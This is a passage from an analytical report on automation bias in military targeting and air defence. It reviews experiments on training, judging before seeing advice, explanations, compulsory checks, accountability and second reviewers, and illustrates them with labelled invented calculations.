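In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice the missed fault before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed alarms. The percentages fit 8 students out of 10 and 2 out of 11, so the groups were tiny, but the difference was statistically significant.

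By the second missed alarm, the gap had almost disappeared (22 against 18 per cent). The warned students had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training. So the training helped mainly with the first failure, which in a targeting cell could be a strike on civilians.

Experience of missed alarms made little difference to whether students followed wrong advice. The test ended with a false diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students acted on it, with nearly equal proportions in the two groups. Those who followed it had looked at an average of 49 per cent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 89 per cent for those who caught the error.

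If the same holds for targeting, an officer who has practised rejecting wrong names may still fail to look for civilians whom the software has not flagged. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs. The warning clearly didn't help enough, and because everyone received it, their experiment can't show whether it helped at all.

### Who still followed wrong advice

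In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested the effect of exposure to wrong advice in a study of 88 engineering students. The students first spent about four hours learning the system and practising diagnosing faults without the automated aid. Only those who passed a test took part. The aid gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the main session. All of them then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the aid gave a false one.

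Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed the false diagnosis (20 per cent), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (5 per cent). The difference was statistically significant, but one more error in the second group would have made it non-significant. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference, though with only 11 errors in total the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

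Six of those 11 students had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one, but four could not report the contradiction correctly when the experimenters asked what the readings had been. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, although it had been much too low. Only one student knew about all the contrary evidence and followed the aid anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why.

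That student comes closest to the strong form of automation bias. Reichenbach and colleagues describe the other four as looking without seeing. Some of them may have misremembered the readings to fit the choice they had just made, since the questions came afterwards. Either way, a computer log showing that an officer opened every file on a man doesn't prove she took in their contents. Training officers only to open the right files wouldn't help with this kind of error.

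Even without an earlier failure, only 20 per cent of these students followed wrong advice, compared with 74 per cent in Bahner's experiment. This may be because they had all passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. If so, it would support practising without the aid. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, and students were not randomly assigned between them.

In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic, writing that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey also co-wrote the paper on the experiment with 88 students that same year. The review and the experiment are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated, because two students still made the error after seeing the aid fail. But the experiment is evidence against the stronger claim that training makes no difference.

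### An exercise with 100 nominations

Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues report how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. An army would need this figure, because training that makes officers reject every recommendation would look perfect if instructors counted only the errors caught.

Suppose an instructor gives each officer 100 nominations, 90 good and 10 with planted errors. The instructor counts how many bad nominations the officer catches and how many good ones the officer refuses. The figures below are invented.

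| Reviewer | Bad ones caught (of 10) | Good ones refused (of 90) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Bad share of approved names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10% |
| Before training | 3 | 2 | 91 | 7% |
| After training that improves checking | 8 | 5 | 93 | 2% |
| After training that mostly adds suspicion | 8 | 45 | 53 | 4% |
| Refuses everything | 10 | 90 | 10 | none approved |

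The two training courses look equally good if the instructor counts only the bad nominations caught. Counting all correct decisions is also misleading, because an officer who approves every nomination without reading it scores 90, only three points below the best reviewer in the table.

Compared with no training, the course that improves checking stops five more wrongful attacks and three more rightful ones. It is worthwhile if a wrongful attack does more than 0.6 times as much harm as a rightful one does good. The course that mostly adds suspicion also stops five more wrongful attacks, but it stops 43 more rightful ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 8.6 times the good. A commander might accept that for strikes on houses, but in air defence each target wrongly spared could be a missile that gets through.

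Ten planted errors are too few to grade one officer reliably. An officer who catches half of all bad nominations in the long run would catch eight or more out of ten in about 5 per cent of sessions. The exercise is better suited to comparing groups, because twenty officers would face 200 planted errors between them. Those 200 results provide less evidence if the officers all share the same ten cases.

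To find out whether a course works, the army would have to assign some officers to it at random and give the rest only a warning. The test should use new nominations, including at least one type of error the course didn't cover. Otherwise officers could do well by remembering the examples, and the Berlin results suggest that what people learn from one type of failure may not carry over to another.

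The share of bad nominations also affects how many of an officer's refusals are right. In the exercise, 8 of the 13 refusals by the officer with the improved checking were right. If only 1 per cent of nominations are bad in the field, she would catch 8 of the 10 bad ones in every 1,000 but also refuse 55 of the 990 good ones, so only 8 of her 63 refusals would be right. Her commander might decide that the course had made her paranoid, even though she was reviewing exactly as before. Instructors could use a more realistic share, but they would then need a much longer exercise to observe the same number of errors.

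### Patriot training after 2003

After the two shoot-downs, the US Army added similar incidents to Patriot training and taught soldiers how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted Patriot isn't always right. But he wrote in 2017 that training was not substantially longer and that most changes were additions to old courses. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

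Hawley argues that a crew trained on fixed routines can become very good at them and mistake this for readiness to fight. He says research indicates that people need several years of full-time work to become even moderately expert at operating such a system. He favours deliberate practice over simply adding a few scenarios. In deliberate practice, experts guide trainees through hard cases that stretch their skill. The Defense Science Board similarly called for "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

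Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school tried this kind of training with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Hawley called the results positive in Armed Forces Journal but gave no figures. His team had also helped design the training, so an independent test with a comparison group would be more convincing. Afterwards, units could acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to reorganise its teaching around deliberate practice.

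The closest thing to outcome data comes from the later software test in which fratricides like those of 2003 occurred again. The unit trained for the test in 2005 and 2006. Hawley reports that the soldiers completed the scheduled training without reaching the performance goals, and that they got too little feedback on their mistakes. This shows that the training was inadequate, but not whether Hawley's alternative would have worked, because those soldiers never received it.

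After a later operational test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. He gives no rates from before and after the changes, so training may have reduced mistakes without eliminating them.

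A good combat record wouldn't settle the question either. According to Hawley, Patriot batteries still needed the Air Force's permission to fire in 2017, which could prevent mistaken launches even if crews were no better at spotting a false track. The number of engagements is also small. Even if engagements still hit friendly aircraft at the old rate of 2 in 11, there would be about an 11 per cent chance that none of the next 11 did.

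### West Point's education

Kahn and colleagues suggest that education helps explain why West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians. All cadets learn about military technology and high-stakes decisions, and the academy teaches them to work with AI. West Point's official theme for the academic year of the survey was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove the training caused the difference.

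The researchers recruited from a compulsory course to reach cadets in every field of study, which makes the sample more representative of West Point. But the study had no comparison group of untrained cadets, so it can't separate the effect of the teaching from the effects of selection or skill at the task.

The academy could create a comparison group without denying anyone the training. It could randomly assign half of a class to take an AI course in the autumn and the other half in the spring, then test everyone in between. If the autumn group caught more wrong advice without rejecting more good advice, the course would be the likely reason. Testing both groups on identifying aircraft without the machine's advice would show whether the course had improved that skill or only their use of the advice.

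### How quickly the effect fades

In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust in the aid dropped sharply after a false diagnosis and took about 20 correct ones to recover. An officer who handles 50 nominations a day would reach that number in less than half a day. But the students didn't check less as their trust recovered. Over the two hours, those who had seen an early failure looked at 97 per cent of the readings needed to verify correct diagnoses, compared with 92 per cent for those who hadn't. An army that judged training only by asking officers how much they trusted the software could wrongly conclude that the training had worn off.

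Two hours is still very short compared with a posting, and in both this experiment and Bahner's, the failure and the test happened on the same day. The students also worked with an aid that failed at least once in a few hours, whereas a good targeting system might go for weeks without an error that anyone notices. If checking depends on how often it finds an error, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention implies, the habit should weaken over those weeks. Armies could test this by repeating the planted-error exercise after one month and again after six, with different officers each time so that the first retest doesn't act as a refresher.

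Regular planted errors could keep officers checking, but the evidence on whether they would also make officers too distrustful is mixed. Students in Dzindolet's experiment came to distrust even a reliable aid after seeing it err. But in Bahner's experiment, students who had experienced missed alarms checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did, so they seem to have distrusted only the function that had failed. In Reichenbach's experiment, students who had seen an early failure checked more readings without taking significantly longer to decide. More checking isn't excessive distrust if the person still accepts correct advice, but without figures on wrongly rejected diagnoses, it is unclear whether these students did.

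Distrust would be most dangerous in a mass missile attack. Hawley warns that operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed, because the system must be left to engage many missiles at once. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the software and when to examine its output more closely. A Patriot course would therefore have to include scenarios with real attacks, in which the crew should let the system fire, as well as false tracks that the crew should reject.

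## Tests of interface design, explanation and accountability

An army can also change the officer's task, for example by hiding the software's recommendation until she has recorded her own view, or by making her justify each approval. In their review, Romeo and Conti concluded that the most promising remedies make people engage with the evidence themselves, and that explanations are often not enough to improve decisions. Only five of the 35 studies they reviewed concerned national security, and the largest group came from health care.

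### Judging before seeing the advice

An officer who sees the software's label first may then look for evidence that fits it. If she has to record her own answer before the label appears, she looks at the evidence without a label to confirm.

An AI's wrong suggestion can sway even experienced specialists. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with scores suggested by an AI. When the AI's score was wrong, accuracy dropped from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced and from about 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

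Agudo and colleagues found that people who saw an AI's suggestion before forming a judgement were more likely to accept it when it was wrong than people who judged first. But judging first can also lead people to disregard good advice. In a study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues, seeing the AI's opinion first improved accuracy overall, although wrong advice had more influence. Participants who judged first sometimes held too firmly to their own diagnosis, or came to trust the AI too much.

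Buçinca and colleagues compared three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's answer: having them ask for the advice, wait for it, or decide first and then revise. Romeo and Conti report that these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations or a display of the AI's uncertainty did, and that all of them performed similarly when the AI was right. Participants preferred the less demanding displays, and their preferences correlated negatively with how well they performed. An army that let its operators choose the interface might therefore get one that does less to stop them relying on wrong advice.

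Recording a first answer doesn't stop people from abandoning it, as Holbrook's students often did. But a commander who has an officer's first and final answers can see how often she abandons the first and, if the truth emerges later, whether she was right to.

Officers cannot easily judge a nomination before learning what the software recommended, because the name is in the queue on the software's recommendation. To hide this, staff would have to remove the score and mix in files on people the software had not flagged, and officers would then spend part of their day reviewing people nobody had proposed to attack.

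Time is the other obstacle. Cao and colleagues found that when people judged first, having less time for the final decision made them rely more on the AI's suggestion, while having longer to look at the evidence beforehand encouraged them to trust their own judgement. If 20 people had to make 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A 30-second first judgement would take up more than 40 per cent of that, though they ought to spend some of those 30 seconds on the evidence anyway.

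### Confidence figures and source data

A confidence figure can show an officer which files to check most closely. Suppose ten of 100 nominations are wrong. The software gives 50 of them a 98 per cent chance of being right and the other 50 an 82 per cent chance, and both figures are accurate. Nine of the ten wrong nominations are then in the less certain half. If she checked only that half, she could spend twice as long on each file.

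However, the figure can reflect only the data the software has. A man who has been given a militant's old phone might score 98 per cent. If the officer cannot test the figure, it is one more recommendation for her to accept or reject.

Source data lets an operator test the system's recommendation. Kupfer and colleagues studied people selecting job candidates with an AI dashboard, and found that more thorough checking led to more accurate decisions. People who saw highly summarised data checked less, although their decisions were no worse. Warning people that the AI could make errors led them to check more.

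Holbrook's participants deferred despite a similar warning, but unlike Kupfer's, they had no data to examine. A warning is more likely to help if the person can act on it. In a targeting system, showing the date of the latest satellite image might help more than a general caution, because an officer who sees that the image is eight years old knows to ask for a newer one.

### Explanations

An explanation helps when it gives the officer something to check. If the software shows that a man's phone belonged to a known militant until March, she can try to find out who has it now. If it shows only that his contacts resemble a militant's, she has little to look up, and the explanation would be the same whether he was a militant or a militant's cousin. It may still make the system seem careful, and so lead her to trust the nomination more than she should.

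Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a scan that influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. The radiologists had probably concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. A box drawn around a vehicle on a drone feed could similarly make an officer less likely to notice the people beside it.

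Changing the format of explanations has not solved the problem of over-reliance. Naiseh and colleagues found that offering several types of explanation did not significantly improve people's ability to detect wrong recommendations. In the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, very simple explanations could increase over-reliance, and so could complex ones, because they took so much effort to process.

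The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses also affects how much they rely on it. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Explanations made people more confident in themselves but did not correct either first impression.

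*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found contradictions throughout the research on explainable AI. Some studies reported that people considered a recommendation for longer when they also saw evidence against it, while others found that this only added mental effort. Model cards, which describe a system's training data and known biases, reduced automation bias in one study and had no effect in others. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the contradictions partly to vague descriptions of the tasks and too little testing with the systems' intended users.

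The Israeli targeting experiment tested military personnel. But to learn whether explanations help them catch bad nominations, a researcher would have to attach equally plausible explanations to good and bad nominations and count how many of each they approve.

### Compulsory checks

Designers can require an officer to verify a recommendation before she accepts it. Skitka tested the mildest form of this requirement in her experiment with individuals and pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and a second that they must. She told a third group that they must check and warned them that people tend to over-rely on such aids. Out of six wrong instructions, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 respectively, which are called commission errors. The third group made significantly fewer of these errors than the other two, but still followed 43 per cent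 of the wrong instructions.

The order to verify had no significant effect without the lesson about over-reliance, but each group contained only about 32 individuals or pairs. Given the spread of the scores, the order could have prevented as many as one and a half of the six errors, or done slight harm.

The on-screen word "Verify" may have failed to help because it appeared beside every instruction, right or wrong, so users could not tell from it which ones to doubt. A confirmation box has the same weakness, and if the software is usually right, users can soon start clicking it out of habit.

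It is harder to fill in a form without looking at the data when the form requires a specific fact. Before firing, for example, an air-defence operator might have to enter a track's altitude twice, several seconds apart, and state whether the aircraft was climbing. This check would have been useful on the USS Vincennes, where several people repeated that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. But a crew with ten seconds to decide wouldn't have time for it, and intelligence officers in a hurry could paste in the software's own summary.

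Requiring the step only for doubtful cases would save time and might keep it from becoming routine. It could also cause new omissions, because officers could take the absence of a prompt to mean that nothing needed checking.

### Having to justify a decision

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to look for evidence they can cite. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this by requiring participants in a flight simulation to justify their strategies and results. Cummings reports that these participants made fewer errors of both omission and commission and performed better overall. Errors fell when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This gives no reason to think that making officers answer for their speed or number of targets would improve checking, and doing so might well make checking worse.

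Mosier and colleagues also imposed accountability on professional pilots in a simulator, but it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, whether or not the experimenters had made them accountable. The experimenters found this only in a later analysis, and conscientiousness may explain both the feeling and the checking. Pilots may also arrive with a sense of accountability that students lack, in which case an experimenter's instructions would add little.

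Telling people they are responsible for a decision has less effect than making them explain it. In Kupfer's dashboard study, emphasising responsibility did not significantly affect how thoroughly people checked. Reminding officers on screen that the decision is theirs is therefore unlikely to make them check much more thoroughly.

In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published experiments on accountability in the use of automation. One was the simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. The other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task with a decision aid that was 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Wilkins reports that accountability reduced errors in both.

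An authority figure was present in both experiments, so Wilkins tried a computer game without one. Half of the 40 players expected an interview afterwards, and the rest were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups' scores differed significantly, but their ratings of how prepared they were to justify their decisions did not. The difference in scores might have come from the second group's belief that their play didn't matter. It is still unknown how long any effect of accountability lasts, which matters because an officer may review nominations for months.

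The effect of accountability could depend as much on who reviews a decision as on the requirement to justify it. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before deciding and don't know their audience's views. An officer generally knows what her commander wants. If he has been asking for more targets, approval will be easier to defend than refusal, and a high score from the system may be all the justification she needs. She would have more reason to check the system's recommendations if she had to explain her decisions to a reviewer outside the chain of command who picked cases at random and asked what evidence she had examined.

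### Second reviewers

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports an experiment in which pairs were no better than individuals at catching errors. A related NASA experiment with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes as people working alone. Cummings concludes that designers should involve as few people as possible in each decision, so that nobody can leave responsibility to somebody else. She adds that the computer may act as another member of the group.

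Even two diligent reviewers may not provide two independent checks. Suppose each catches 60 per cent of bad nominations. If their errors are independent, together they catch 84 per cent. But if the files for 30 per cent of bad nominations show no sign of the error, neither reviewer can catch those from the file alone. To catch 60 per cent overall, each must catch about 86 per cent of the rest. If their errors on the rest are independent, together they catch 69 per cent of all bad nominations, so the second reviewer adds 9 percentage points instead of 24.

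A second reviewer also adds false refusals. Suppose each reviewer independently refuses 5 per cent of good nominations, and either can stop an attack. In a batch of 90 good and ten bad nominations, adding the second reviewer stops about four more rightful attacks. If the checks are fully independent, she also stops 2.4 more wrongful ones, so adding her is worthwhile if a wrongful attack does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a rightful one does good. If both reviewers read the same flawed file, she stops fewer than one more wrongful attack, and the threshold rises to about five times.

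To check a decision independently, the second reviewer should use a source that the first did not, and should not see the software's score or the first reviewer's verdict. A call to someone who knows the neighbourhood might reveal that a phone has changed hands, whereas a second reading of the same phone records probably wouldn't. Skitka's experiment didn't test this arrangement, because both members of each pair monitored the same instruments and the same aid. Its result is therefore evidence against adding a person to an existing screen, but it doesn't show whether a separate investigation would help.

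### Official requirements

Governments have begun to ask for measures against automation bias without specifying what the measures must achieve. Under the 2023 Political Declaration, personnel should be trained to "sufficiently understand" AI systems, but the training provision does not define a sufficient level of performance.

A provisional text from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, goes beyond training with a directive, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". They still described the text as provisional in May 2026. As of October 2026, after the group's meetings that year, it remains uncertain whether states will adopt the directive.

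Neither provision includes a test of whether a measure works. A government could cite Skitka's "Verify" prompt as a measure to mitigate automation bias, even though the prompt had no detectable effect. A display that made officers refuse most sound recommendations might also qualify, since neither provision mentions false refusals. A usable standard would set a minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch, a maximum share of sound recommendations they may refuse, and the time they have for each decision.
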